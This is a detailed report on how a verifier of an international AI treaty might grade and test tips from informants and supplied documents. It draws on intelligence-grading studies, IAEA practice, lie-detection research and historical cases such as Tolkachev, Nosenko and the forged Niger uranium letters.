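The captains agreed fairly well on the order of the grades. When they gave probabilities for the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the rank correlation between pairs of captains averaged 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed much less on the probability each grade stood for. Their estimates of the chance that a report marked only "possibly true" was true ran from 40% to 80%, and the range for "fairly reliable" was the same. If a verifier acted on any claim above 60%, whether it acted on a "possibly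 true" report would depend on which assessor's estimate it used.

Assessors also tend to give both marks the same level. Samet describes an earlier study in which Baker, McKendry and Mace examined reports from an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried both marks. Among those that did, 87% had matching levels (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone made up 74%. When Samet gave the 37 captains one mark and asked how likely each level of the other was, 27 treated the two as linked. Two-thirds of the group doubted that they could judge the two independently.

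Some of this linking is reasonable. As Samet points out, if the assessor knows nothing except who sent a report, the source's record is the best available guide to whether it is true. But if an assessor gives a claim a 2 because the source is a B, a reader who takes the 2 as further support counts the source's record twice. One remedy would be for a different person to grade the information without seeing the source's letter, though Samet did not test this. In an earlier study by Baker and Mace, a simpler aid, a flow chart of questions, did not make officers on an intelligence course any better at assigning the marks. The officers' marks differed from the instructors' answer about 15% of the time for the source and 49% for the information.

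Officers also seem to read F as a bad mark. Samet asked the 27 captains who linked the scales to guess the missing information mark on a report from an F source. They put a 20% chance on a 1 or a 2, close to the 22% they gave for an E source, and 40% on a 4 or a 5. This is indirect evidence, because they were guessing the mark and not judging whether the report was true. Still, a verifier whose informants are mostly strangers would do well to write "unknown" next to an F.

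The information mark mattered more to the captains than the source mark. In 100 paired comparisons, Samet showed them warnings about two camps, such as an A3 and a C1, and asked which camp the enemy was more likely to attack. The captains chose the camp whose warning had the better information mark 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. On average, they gave an E1 report a 75% chance of being true and an A5 report a 38% chance.

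Later experiments are less clear. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) found no such imbalance in two small experiments with a total of 57 intelligence analysts. In a follow-up, 74 Canadian and British analysts rated codes alone on 100-point scales. They rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5, but their ratings did not differ significantly between C1 and A3 or between E3 and C5. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they gave more weight to the source. Samet's captains judged a concrete warning about an attack, while these analysts saw only letters and numbers, which may explain the difference.

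The 2023 experiments also suggested that analysts contradict their own earlier ratings more often when the two marks conflict, but that result did not hold up when researchers measured the errors differently. In the follow-up, 175 members of the public, few of whom knew the scales, answered much as the analysts had. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that hiring people with intelligence backgrounds will make its grades consistent.

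### Probabilities in place of labels

Samet concluded that the Army should replace the two marks with a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, taking into account the source, any confirming or conflicting reports and the circumstances. He would still keep a record of each source's reliability, perhaps with separate scores for different subjects. A chip supplier's accountant, for example, might be right about every shipment and still be wrong about what the chips were used for. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale, though more than 80% blamed the problems on officers rather than the scales.

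Brown and Shuford (1973) of RAND had made a similar case two years earlier in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*. They argued that numbers are more precise than words, and that staff can later score them against what happened. If an assessor gives each of many claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them should prove true.

An AI verifier might wait years for a useful score. If a perfectly calibrated assessor gave each of 20 claims a 70% probability, they would expect 14 to be true, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 10 to 18. Many claims would never reach a clear answer. The numbers would still be useful from the start because they show an assessor's reasoning. In the data-centre example, an assessor who sees a 20% chance that the chips are there, and a 50% chance of illegal training if they are, must give the training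 claim a 10% probability. A colleague can then challenge either figure.

Other researchers would rather change the questions than the scale. Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* that current methods hide subjective judgment instead of guiding it, and they want flexible guidelines that suit the context. Officers also struggle to separate facts from interpretations, according to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024). In *Facts versus Interpretations in Intelligence*, Icard traces this failure through experiments from 1968 to 1973 and proposes replacing the graded classification with a descriptive one. Its nine categories combine an honest, imprecise or dishonest source with true, indeterminate or false content. However, an assessor would rarely know enough about a newly arrived report to call its source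 dishonest.

A verifier could combine these ideas with little extra work. For each claim, the assessor would write down a probability, the reason for it and the informant's basis for the claim, and would describe the source's record in a separate sentence. The Admiralty code would still be worth adding when the verifier exchanges reports with governments whose staff already use it.

### Tips from one government about another

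Many allegations would reach the verifier through a government, which might have its own informant. The IAEA already receives information of this kind. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's safeguards department sorts information into three streams. The first is what a state reports about itself, whether required or voluntary. The second is data the agency collects, mostly through inspections. The third, "other relevant information", covers open sources, the agency's databases and anything that states volunteer about other states.

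Analysts compare the three streams and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Krawec credits this cross-checking with making the system work. If one state alleged that another was enriching uranium at an undeclared workshop, for example, analysts could compare the allegation with the accused state's declarations, inspection results and published trade records instead of relying on the accusing state's word alone.

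According to Krawec, the agency's software searches open sources for nuclear keywords, collects new items twice a day and tags each with the countries and facilities it concerns. It also ranks items by predicted relevance, not by whether they are true. An analyst responsible for the country then confirms or discards each item and corrects the tags. A verifier could keep a similar log of what governments volunteer, so that a tip about one data centre appears beside everything else known about that site.

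The three streams sort information by where it comes from, not by how far it can be trusted. The "other relevant information" stream includes both newspaper articles and intelligence services' accounts of secret informants. A verifier would need to grade the state that passes on a tip separately from the person who supplied it. A government might have earned a B by passing on ten accurate tips from satellite pictures, but if its eleventh comes from an engineer whom nobody at the verifier has met, the engineer still gets an F.

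The IAEA's yearly cycle would also be too slow for some AI cases. A forbidden training run could finish within months, and an operator could then delete the logs and move the chips. The verifier would need to compare a new tip with its records within days, and keep the annual review for tips it could neither confirm nor dismiss.

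## Testing whether the informant is who they say and knows what they claim

An unknown informant starts with an F for reliability, and the verifier must validate them before giving a higher grade. Identity and employment are sensible first checks because the verifier can compare them with records it already holds. Later checks take more of the informant's time and may put them in more danger. Suppose the hypothetical night technician who reported 9,000 undeclared chips in Hall 4 now gives her name.

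### Identity, job and dates

Staff first need to know that the named person exists and is the one talking to them. They can check her face against a passport and staff badge, preferably in person, and then her job title and employment dates against the site's staff list. Dates deserve particular care because Curveball's employer had dismissed him in the year his secret work supposedly began. Shift rosters would show whether the technician was on duty on the nights she claims to have counted racks.

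Baker and colleagues suggest ways to confirm the identity of AI staff, though they were thinking of a state that sends impostors to interviews or leaves key people out. The same checks would help with an informant, but a capable organisation could fake each of them.

| Check | How someone could fake it | What is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Publication record | Use a real researcher's name, add a name to a genuine paper or post AI-written papers | Co-authors who remember the work |
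| Social media | Buy an old account or run an invented one for months | Old posts by other people that mention the person |
| Knowledge expected of the role | Study public papers, take coaching from an engineer or consult an AI model during a remote interview | Knowledge of one particular workplace, given in person |
| Normal number of staff for the work | Pad the list with employees from another project | Payroll and office records that match the list |

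Fabricators may now pass these checks more easily. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, warns that a language model can write a backstory for an official with a plausible job title and then supply him with endless false information. Previously, few people could keep up such a persona through vetting. The most useful evidence is therefore traces that other people left years ago, before anyone had a reason to lie.

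An intelligence service could pass every check in the table by recruiting a genuine employee. In a small field, colleagues might know whether someone's account of their career makes sense. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students, and that the leading groups know each other. A phone call to one of these groups could reveal that an informant is an impostor, but it could just as easily give away the identity of an honest one.

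### Access to the facts claimed

A real employee may never have seen what she describes. For each claim, the assessor should write down what access it requires, such as a badge that opens a door, an account that can read computing logs or a place in a meeting. Staff can then check whether the informant's job provided it. The technician claims that managers closed Hall 4 to most staff in March, so staff should ask how she got in to count the racks. She may have entered on a weekly round to change air filters, for example, which maintenance records might confirm. Her own access cannot support her claim about illegal training, because she heard it from a friend.

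An informant's access can also be suspiciously broad. No single job would let a technician count the racks and also obtain the training code, the finance director's emails and a minister's orders. Several employees may have pooled what they knew, or an intelligence service may have assembled the file, so the verifier should ask the informant where she got each item.

The employer holds most of the evidence about an informant's access, so the verifier should collect badge records routinely, just as it would collect staff lists.

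### Why money, asylum or anger does not make a report false

An informant's motive is useful mainly for predicting what they might distort. If honest informants often have the same motives as dishonest ones, identifying a motive does little to tell them apart.

An informant who stands to gain from a report may still be telling the truth. Beri and Baker cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose lawsuits entitled them to 15–25% of whatever the US government recovered. The whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. People tend to describe their own motives kindly, but everyone in the group stood to be paid, so the prospect of payment is no evidence that any particular one of them lied. Similarly, an asylum seeker may have invented a violation to get a visa, or may need the visa because he reported a real one.

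Staff should check whether an informant's account grew more dramatic around the dates of payments or asylum hearings, since Curveball's reporting improved while he was seeking residence. If an informant is angry at a manager, staff can check whether the accusations go beyond what the informant could have seen. An informant who took part in the violation has reason to play down their own role, but may know far more than a bystander. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit.

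Informants may also exaggerate because they sincerely fear AI. Mulligan thinks many potential sources in the field are conflicted about their work, partly because it may be dangerous. An engineer who believes a training run could kill everyone has an excellent reason to report it, and some reason to call it a violation even if that is unclear.

### Earlier complaints and other contacts

Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported to someone inside their organisation, and at least 67% made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. An honest informant may therefore have complained to a manager or colleague before approaching the verifier. A dated message to a friend could show that the informant was telling the same story before any reward was on offer.

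Staff should also ask who suggested contacting the verifier, who helped write the statement, and whether the informant has spoken to journalists, exile groups, rival companies or foreign officials. These contacts do not disqualify an informant, since someone in danger may well have tried an embassy first. Hiding them is more worrying, although the informant may be doing so to protect somebody.

### Asking for details without giving them away

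An interviewer can easily give an informant the answers through the wording of a question. A technician who is asked "Did they cover the cameras in April?" learns that there are cameras and that someone may have covered them in April. "What changed in the corridor this spring?" gives away much less. The safest start is to ask her to describe an ordinary shift from arrival to departure, without mentioning Hall 4.

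The next questions should come from facts that the verifier already holds and outsiders cannot easily find, such as which door night staff use or what the inspectors' own seals look like. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest asking employees for information that should match their employer's declarations. One of the interviewer's colleagues should keep the answers outside the room, since an interviewer who does not know them cannot hint at them. Nobody should tell the informant which answers were right. Staff should record every question, because the full list would show a hostile service what the verifier knows.

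Suppose the technician correctly answers five such questions, each with four equally plausible answers. Someone guessing would get all five right about once in 1,000 attempts. Guessing is therefore unlikely, but an intelligence service with a floor plan or an employee on site could have supplied the answers.

The questions also have to test the allegation itself. Curveball had worked at the design centre and could describe its staff and legitimate projects, so he would have passed a general test of insider knowledge. For Hall 4, useful questions include how the technician counted the racks, what stood there before and who delivered them.

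Staff can interview the informant again some weeks later, with a different interviewer and the topics in a different order, and compare the account with the original recording. Places, dates and people should stay broadly the same, though small details may shift, as they do in any memory. A word-for-word repetition suggests rehearsal, but frightened people who are telling the truth also rehearse. New details that match something the interviewer or the press has just mentioned should count for very little.

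### When the informant stays anonymous

The CIA faced this problem in Moscow in January 1977, when a Russian approached its local chief at a petrol station and dropped a note into his car asking for a confidential meeting with an American official. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes what followed, drawing on the CIA's operational files.

Headquarters refused to reply. The KGB, the Soviet security service, often used dangles, people it controlled who posed as willing informants, to identify CIA officers and learn their methods. The man had not given his name or shown that he knew anything secret. He tried again twice in February, and in May he banged on the chief's car, but the chief ignored him.

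In December he sent a letter with two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Analysts found them very interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, which headquarters apparently required before it would risk a meeting. Headquarters refused again in January 1978. The man understood that the Americans were afraid to meet someone who had not identified himself, but he was afraid to put his identity on paper. In February he passed the new chief a note with all but two digits of his phone number, and held up the missing digits on pieces of plywood at a bus stop as the chief's wife drove past.

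On 1 March he handed over 11 more pages and finally gave his name, Adolf Tolkachev, and his employer, a Moscow radar institute. Letters in secret writing that September convinced senior managers that he was genuine. A CIA officer first met him on New Year's Day 1979, almost two years after the approach at the petrol station. His information matched what the United States already had from photographs and intercepted communications, and military officials estimated that it saved up to five years of research and development. The Soviet Union executed him in 1986, after a former CIA officer betrayed him.

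Tolkachev was paid, but he was also angry at the state. He told a CIA officer that its brutal treatment of his wife's parents was a key reason he worked against it. Royden, himself a career CIA officer, thinks his colleagues had good reasons to be cautious. The delay still did harm, and Tolkachev had written that he would give up if his last attempt failed.

He could establish his credibility in stages because each note contained something experts could check. An anonymous technician could do the same over a web form. She might agree a code word with staff so they know later messages come from her, and then correctly predict next Thursday's power test. Beri and Baker recommend that anonymous informants be able to report through a lawyer. The technician's lawyer could also look at her passport and employment contract and confirm her job without naming her. None of this shows that the chips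 exist, but it could justify asking the electricity supplier for records.

### What research shows about spotting lies

People are bad at detecting lies by watching and listening. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who classified 54% of statements correctly, while guessing would have got 50% right. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. People with professional experience, such as police officers, did no better than others.

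Interviewers judge honesty better when they already hold some evidence. In a method called strategic use of evidence, they withhold it until the interviewee has given a full account. A liar who does not know about a badge record may deny having entered a room. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, trained half of 82 police trainees in the method and had all of them question volunteers about a staged theft. The trained half judged 85% of cases correctly, against 56% for the others. When Luke, Hartwig and colleagues (2016) tested American officers in *Training in the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique*, those trained in the method judged 65% of cases correctly, against 43% for the others.

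An interviewer can use the verifiability approach without prior evidence. They ask for details that someone could check, such as named witnesses, phone calls or card payments, on the theory that liars avoid them. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) pooled the experiments and found that truth-tellers gave more of these details, but the gap was only around half a standard deviation. At that size, even the best cut-off would sort about 60% of liars and truth-tellers correctly. Checking the details is far more informative than counting them, though a call to a named witness may expose the informant.

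Psychologists designed the cognitive interview to improve recall. The interviewee mentally returns to the scene, reports everything and may go through events in a different order. Köhnken, Milne and colleagues (1999), in *The Cognitive Interview*, found that it raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations compared with an ordinary interview, and the number of errors by 0.28. The method would suit an honest technician trying to remember a hall she saw months ago.

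Researchers disagree about how much new interview methods improve lie detection. *A Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) reported 71% accuracy for methods that make lying mentally harder, compared with 56% for standard ones. Levine, Blair and Carpenter re-examined those studies in 2018 and argued that much of the advantage came from unreliable data. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) argued that small samples and selective publication may have made the known signs of lying look much stronger than they are. Most of the volunteers had also prepared for only minutes, whereas a planted informant might rehearse for months. A verifier should use these methods to collect details it can check, not to rate an informant's honesty from their manner.

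### Why a polygraph would not settle the matter

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used 57 studies to estimate its accuracy. Among people not trained to beat the test, the polygraph distinguished lies from truth about a specific incident at rates well above chance but well below perfection. The studies probably overstated its accuracy in real use. Fear can produce the same responses as lying, so an honest informant who is terrified of her government might appear to be lying. A planted informant might have been trained to control those responses.

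The committee also calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than the research justified. The index is the chance that the test rates a random liar as more deceptive than a random truth-teller.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch about 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
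| Keep false alarms low | 2 | 39 | 8 |

Only about one in 200 people who failed at the sensitive setting would be a spy, but most of the spies would pass at the stricter setting.

A verifier would face better odds, because lying is probably much more common among informants than spying is among employees. If 50 of 100 informants were lying and the test performed as it does at the sensitive setting, it would fail 40 liars and 8 honest people, and pass the other 10 liars. But the committee did not expect the test to be that accurate in practice.

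Scher includes polygraphs and lie-detection research among ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, but places them seventh of eight measures against covert projects. Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. The National Research Council similarly advised that any agency using polygraphs for screening should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

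Newer tools have not yet solved the problem. Mulligan cites a system that used facial movements to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field. Even if it kept a 2% error rate for both liars and truth-tellers, testing the same 10,000 employees would wrongly flag about 200 loyal ones alongside the 10 spies. Baker and colleagues add that states could abuse better lie detection.

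### Signs that a service controls the informant

Honest informants ask about their own safety, while a planted one may ask more about the verifier's work, such as who else has reported, how staff learned a fact, or when inspectors will travel. Other warning signs are more freedom to travel or make phone calls than a closely watched job would allow, phrases that also appear in another informant's report, and pressure to inspect one building by a certain date. If an informant can answer unexpected questions only at the next meeting, someone else may be supplying the answers.

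All of these have innocent explanations. The technician presses for an inspection before June because she thinks the chips will move, and she may need a night at work to look something up. Tolkachev approached calmly and chose a spot where snowbanks hid him from the embassy guards, which could have looked like professional training but came from careful planning.

Counterintelligence officers also ask whether a hostile service would have given away the informant's secrets. Very damaging secrets suggest that the informant is genuine, while minor ones prove nothing, since most honest people know only minor things. The test has a serious gap in treaty cases. If one country's service recruits an engineer in a rival's laboratory, it loses nothing by revealing the rival's secrets, and it can pass on any number of true ones to make a false allegation believable.

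Where the informant lives also matters. The KGB regularly ran dangles inside the Soviet Union, where it could watch them. An informant who keeps his job and insists on meeting staff in his own country resembles those dangles more than an informant who leaves with his family does. But an intelligence service can still put pressure on someone abroad through relatives at home.

### How the CIA misjudged a genuine defector

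Investigators who look for signs of control can end up rejecting everyone. Yuri Nosenko, a mid-level KGB officer, volunteered to the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected to the United States in 1964. Several senior CIA officers, including counterintelligence chief James Angleton, believed the KGB had sent him as part of a vast deception. The agency confined him for more than three years.

The CIA (2019) has partly declassified a study of this "Monster Plot" that its operations chief commissioned in June 1976. Five specialists worked on it for about six months and concluded that Nosenko had been a genuine defector from the beginning and that the agency had created the doubts about him itself. His investigators had mistranslated material, left out data and deliberately misused the polygraph. The agency had no written criteria for deciding whether a defector was genuine.

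In the review's best example, Nosenko urged the CIA to recruit two Soviet diplomats who were old friends of his. Other sources confirmed that the men might be open to an approach. The officers handling the case treated this agreement between sources as further evidence that the KGB was offering the two men. Once the officers assumed that every source was part of one plan, they could not count any source as independent, and even accurate information became suspicious.

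The habit probably harmed other cases, though it is hard to say how many. *America's Soviet Sweetheart*, citing the writer David Hoffman, links it to the CIA's neglect of Tolkachev and other Soviet volunteers. But Angleton's influence had ended by 1975, and Royden gives more immediate reasons for the refusals. In early 1977, headquarters feared that a dangle would disrupt other operations planned in Moscow and a coming visit by the new Secretary of State. In January 1978, the Soviet government had just expelled an American official, and headquarters did not want to lose another officer. The 1976 review found that almost all the agency's best Soviet and Eastern European sources had volunteered, so turning volunteers away was a particularly damaging mistake.

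Some still dispute the verdict. Tennent Bagley, one of the officers whom the review blamed, argued against Nosenko in a 2007 book. A reviewer in The Washington Times (2007) found the book's history of Soviet deception impressive, but thought the best published rebuttal was an article by Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who had read the whole file. Heuer reported that Nosenko had identified, or given leads to, some 238 Americans. An editor's introduction to Heuer's *Nosenko* suggests that clearing Nosenko contributed to years of reluctance to suspect anyone, including Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for Moscow.

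A verifier could guard against both habits by writing down, before each check, which result would make it more likely that an intelligence service controls the informant and which would make it less likely. If both results would raise suspicion, the check is worthless. Staff should also repeat the main checks when the informant's job, access or contacts change, because a service can recruit or coerce someone who was honest at the start.

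## Checking documents against known facts: the Niger uranium letters

If an informant hands over documents, the verifier can test those too. An official letter mentions people, offices, dates and quantities, which staff can compare with outside records even if they never learn who wrote it. The IAEA did this in early 2003 with a set of letters about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The US government had held copies for almost four months before passing them on. The IAEA's team reportedly needed a few hours to see that the letters were forgeries.

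### How the letters reached Washington and the IAEA

American officials read about the letters long before they saw them. On 15 October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report, in February 2002, contained the supposed text of an agreement for 500 tons a year, and a third followed in March. The uranium would have been yellowcake, which is made from uranium ore and needs further processing before it can be used in a reactor or a bomb.

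Declassified records withhold the name of the service, but press accounts identify it as Italian. Walsh's *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war* repeats a claim from Western intelligence that an underpaid African diplomat sold the forgeries to the Italians for a few thousand dollars. In this version, the Italians passed the information to Britain's MI6, which passed it to the United States. Britain denied this and said it had not seen the letters until 2003, according to The Independent.

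The letters surfaced in Rome on 9 October 2002, when a journalist from the Italian magazine Panorama gave the US embassy copies and asked it to authenticate them. Her source wanted €15,000 for their publication. The embassy learned from the CIA that the February report was based on these letters, according to a chronology in the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*.

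The embassy sent copies to the State Department, where an analyst in the intelligence bureau, INR, immediately became suspicious. Another paper in the bundle described a military campaign that Niger's embassy in Rome was supposedly organising against the major powers, with Iraq and Iran on the same side. The analyst thought this absurd, and the paper had the same odd-looking stamp as the uranium papers. INR offered copies to other agencies at a meeting on 16 October. The CIA put its copy in a vault, where its inspector general later found it.

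In mid-January 2003 the INR analyst emailed colleagues at other agencies that the uranium agreement was probably a hoax. A CIA analyst who read the email realised that his office had no copy of the letters, and obtained one on 16 January. Twelve days later President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

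Jacques Baute, the French nuclear scientist who led the IAEA's Iraq team, asked the US government on 6 January for details of the alleged deal. He received copies of the letters on 4 February, 29 days later. Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* (2003) dates the IAEA's first request to September 2002, which would make the wait more than four months. Both dates could be right, because the CIA's chronology suggests Baute had asked for information before.

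### What Baute's team found

The team had about half a dozen letters and other communications, many of them on Niger government letterheads. The estimate of a few hours comes from reporters who spoke to UN officials. One of those reporters, Louis Charbonneau, who covered the inspections for Reuters, recalled in BusinessLive that Baute also needed a few Google searches.

The table combines the errors that IAEA officials described to Prospect with the WMD Commission's list, which *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005) reproduces. The last column names a record that would expose each error, though Baute's team may have used a different one.

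| What the papers contained | What was wrong | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A letter of 10 October 2000 in the name of Allele Habibou, foreign minister | He had been out of office since 1989 | Public lists of Niger's past ministers |
| A letter in the name of President Tandja Mamadou | Obviously fake signature | Genuine letters from the president |
| The text of the president's letter | Gross factual mistakes | An ordinary web search |
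| Government letterheads and stamps | Old or flawed letterheads, irregular stamps | Genuine letters from the same offices |
| Titles of officials and government bodies | Incorrect | Niger's official publications |
| A sale of 500 tons | A sixth of Niger's yearly output, which the mines' French-led owners sell in advance | Published production and sales figures |

Some errors are stronger evidence of forgery than others. The Commission's list includes misspelled words, but real civil servants misspell words too. The CIA's reports from the foreign service gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday when it was a Friday, and a clerk could make that mistake. But no genuine letter from October 2000 would carry the signature of a foreign minister who had left office 11 years earlier. The size of the sale makes the deal implausible but doesn't show that the letters are fake, because a corrupt official might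 sign a contract that he could never fulfil.

### From a few hours to a public finding

The IAEA gave its analysis to the American mission in Vienna on 3 March 2003, four weeks after receiving the letters. Four days later its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported to the UN Security Council. His statement, published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, describes what the agency did beyond finding the first mistakes in the letters.

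The IAEA put the allegation to the governments of Iraq and Niger, and both denied it. The denials were weak evidence, since both governments would also have denied a real sale. But Iraq gave a full account of its relations with Niger, including an official's visit to several African countries in February 1999, which Iraq thought might have given rise to the reports. The IAEA also reviewed correspondence from various parts of Niger's government and compared its form, format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. Outside experts agreed with the agency's conclusion that the documents were "not authentic".

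The comparison relied on letters from Niger's government, which was itself accused and could in theory have chosen them to mislead. The check of the minister's dates in office did not depend on Niger's honesty, so the two checks supported each other.

Niger may not have seen the forgeries during this process. Later in 2003, President Tandja's secretary told Walsh that the government first saw them when Walsh and an Italian colleague handed over copies from an internet café. If that is true, the IAEA obtained genuine letters for comparison without showing Niger the suspect ones. That is good practice, because a government that knows which signature is in question can supply samples that favor the result it wants.

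ElBaradei limited his finding on the letters to these specific allegations, which he called unfounded, and promised to follow up any further evidence. At the end of his statement, he went further and reported no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. The forgeries alone could not support that conclusion, because a forger can write a false letter about a real negotiation.

### Britain's other intelligence and the unknown forger

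Britain made this argument in July 2003, when Prime Minister Tony Blair said that the evidence for Iraq's approach to Niger came from "separate intelligence", not from the forged documents. An official inquiry led by Robin Butler later called the British judgment well-founded. Cirincione (2004) points out in *Niger Uranium* that Butler's report also described the intelligence as inconclusive. The intelligence appears to have concerned the 1999 visit. British agencies had reasoned that Iraq might have discussed uranium, because uranium made up three-quarters of Niger's exports and Iraq had bought it there before.

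The IAEA could not test this intelligence as it had tested the letters. *The Report* of the official British inquiry into the war explains that the government could not share it without its supplier's consent. Cirincione argues that the claim mattered little anyway, because Iraq already had more than 500 tons of uranium under IAEA seal, and the mines' owners or foreign governments would have noticed a sale on the scale alleged.

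American agencies also cited other evidence, but it soon proved weak. In November 2002 the US Navy reported that uranium bound for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin. An American official who looked inside in December saw only bales of cotton but did not check for radiation. France had also told Washington it believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium, but in March 2003 the Americans learned that the French had relied on the same letters. By June the CIA had concluded internally that, without the letters, there was too little evidence that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

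The forger's identity remains disputed. An IAEA official told Prospect that someone had cut and pasted old letterheads and signatures, but that the agency did not know who. The magazine raised the possibility of a British propaganda operation, though none of its sources could confirm this. Walsh traced the letters to Niger's embassy in Rome, but Adamou Chekou, the ambassador at the time, told him he knew nothing about them. The Washington Times (2004) reported a suggestion that Italy had forged them to help justify the war, and gave new information about a middleman known as "Giacomo". Depending on who is right, the letters were either the work of a fabricator who wanted money or a planted report, but the IAEA did not need to know which to reject them.

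### Why agencies with the letters missed the forgery

The Senate Intelligence Committee faulted the CIA for not obtaining and examining the letters until well after they became available, as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes. The CIA's analysts thought they didn't need the letters because they believed the foreign service's reports already gave the exact text, and because uranium was not central to their argument that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Without having checked the letters, they then cleared public statements that relied on the uranium claim.

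The reports also had fewer obvious errors than the letters. The first one described Nassirou Sabo, who was foreign minister in October 2000, telling an ambassador that month that the deal was done. The letter that Baute saw from the same month carried Habibou's name. If the report was a summary of that letter, someone had replaced the wrong minister with the right one before the information reached Washington. They may have thought they were correcting a slip, but they removed the most obvious sign of forgery. Two of the five junior officials in the reports did not hold the posts described, and an INR analyst who had recently been second-in-command at the US embassy in Niger did not notice. Checking the names against a staff list would have been more reliable than his memory.

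When CIA analysts finally got the letters, they noticed some inconsistencies and sent the letters to the State Department for translation. The translators finished on 7 February, three days after the IAEA received its copies. According to the Office of the Vice President, the translation did not show the errors in format and grammar that were important clues.

Secrecy limited whom the Americans could ask. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger with general talking points about uranium sales to "countries of concern" that left out the names and dates in the reports. The US ambassador asked him to avoid serving officials because she was already discussing uranium with them. He concluded that there was nothing to the story, but most analysts gave his findings little weight because they expected Niger to deny a real deal. The agencies argued for most of the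 year over whether such a sale was plausible. INR was right that it was implausible, but nobody could settle the argument without checking the documents.

Those who doubted the letters did not pass their doubts on clearly. The CIA's memo of 11 March 2003, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, claimed that the United States had expressed concern about the letters' veracity when it gave them to the IAEA. But the statement quoted in the memo says only that Washington could not confirm the reports and had questions about some specific claims. It does not mention that an INR analyst had already judged the agreement a probable forgery.

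The IAEA had no better evidence than the Americans. It also had only copies, so it could not have examined the original paper or ink, but they were complete and in the original French. The letters contained many statements that anyone could check, and the agency had a direct reason to check them. It could also question both accused governments and announce the result. The method worked partly because the forger was careless. If the forger had looked up Niger's foreign minister and copied a recent letterhead, Baute would have had little more than an implausible tonnage to go on.

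### The alleged Iranian weapons studies

The IAEA faced a much harder case in Iran. From 2005 it examined material that described work on a uranium compound, high-explosive tests and a redesigned missile warhead. The material came from a member state and included more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentations, videos and engineering drawings. Iran called it fabricated, and objected in 2008 that much of it was electronic and could have been manipulated. The IAEA did have much of it only in electronic form, and lacked permission to give Iran copies.

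Iran accepted that some of the facts in the documents were accurate, but said the work was for civilian or conventional military purposes. For example, it acknowledged developing fast-acting detonators and gave the IAEA a conference paper on them by two Iranian researchers. The detonators would suit a nuclear weapon but, as the agency knew, they also had other uses. Iran did not explain what it needed them for, so confirming that they existed could not settle their purpose.

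The IAEA had no equivalent of Habibou's signature to decide the matter, so it checked whether the file was consistent and whether other evidence supported it. The technical work progressed plausibly over time, and the routine correspondence resembled that of a real programme. IAEA staff questioned the state that had supplied the file about its forensic tests and sources. More than ten states provided further information, including procurement and travel records. The agency also used satellite images, published papers and its own interviews, including one with a leading figure in the smuggling network that had supplied Iran.

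In November 2011 the IAEA reported that the information was, "overall, credible". This was a weaker claim than the one it made about Niger, because the agency did not certify each page as genuine and left room for some of the material to be wrong. It did not publish most of the evidence, so outsiders could not repeat the assessment and had to take its word that the states' information was independent. The same caution is necessary here as in 2002, when the French seemed to confirm the American reports but had used the same letters.

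In December 2015 the agency concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive, and that it had continued some activities afterwards. The agency found that these activities had not gone beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Iran continued to deny that it had ever sought nuclear weapons.

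### When no single error decides the matter

A treaty verifier would probably see more files like Iran's than like Niger's. Suppose the Hall 4 technician's friend sends a purchase order for the 9,000 chips, a training log and 40 emails, and staff find no impossible date or absent signatory. As in an interview, the most useful details are ones an outsider could not look up. A delivery number that matches the freight company's private records is much better evidence than the correct name of the finance director, though a thief who had broken into the company's computers could have copied the number.

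Staff should also ask about a document's provenance, the record of where it came from and who has handled it since. If a government supplied the file, they can ask whether that government holds the originals, what tests it ran, and whether anyone translated, summarised or tidied the text. The Sabo discrepancy shows why the last question matters. Forensic tests on the files may add evidence that reading them cannot provide.

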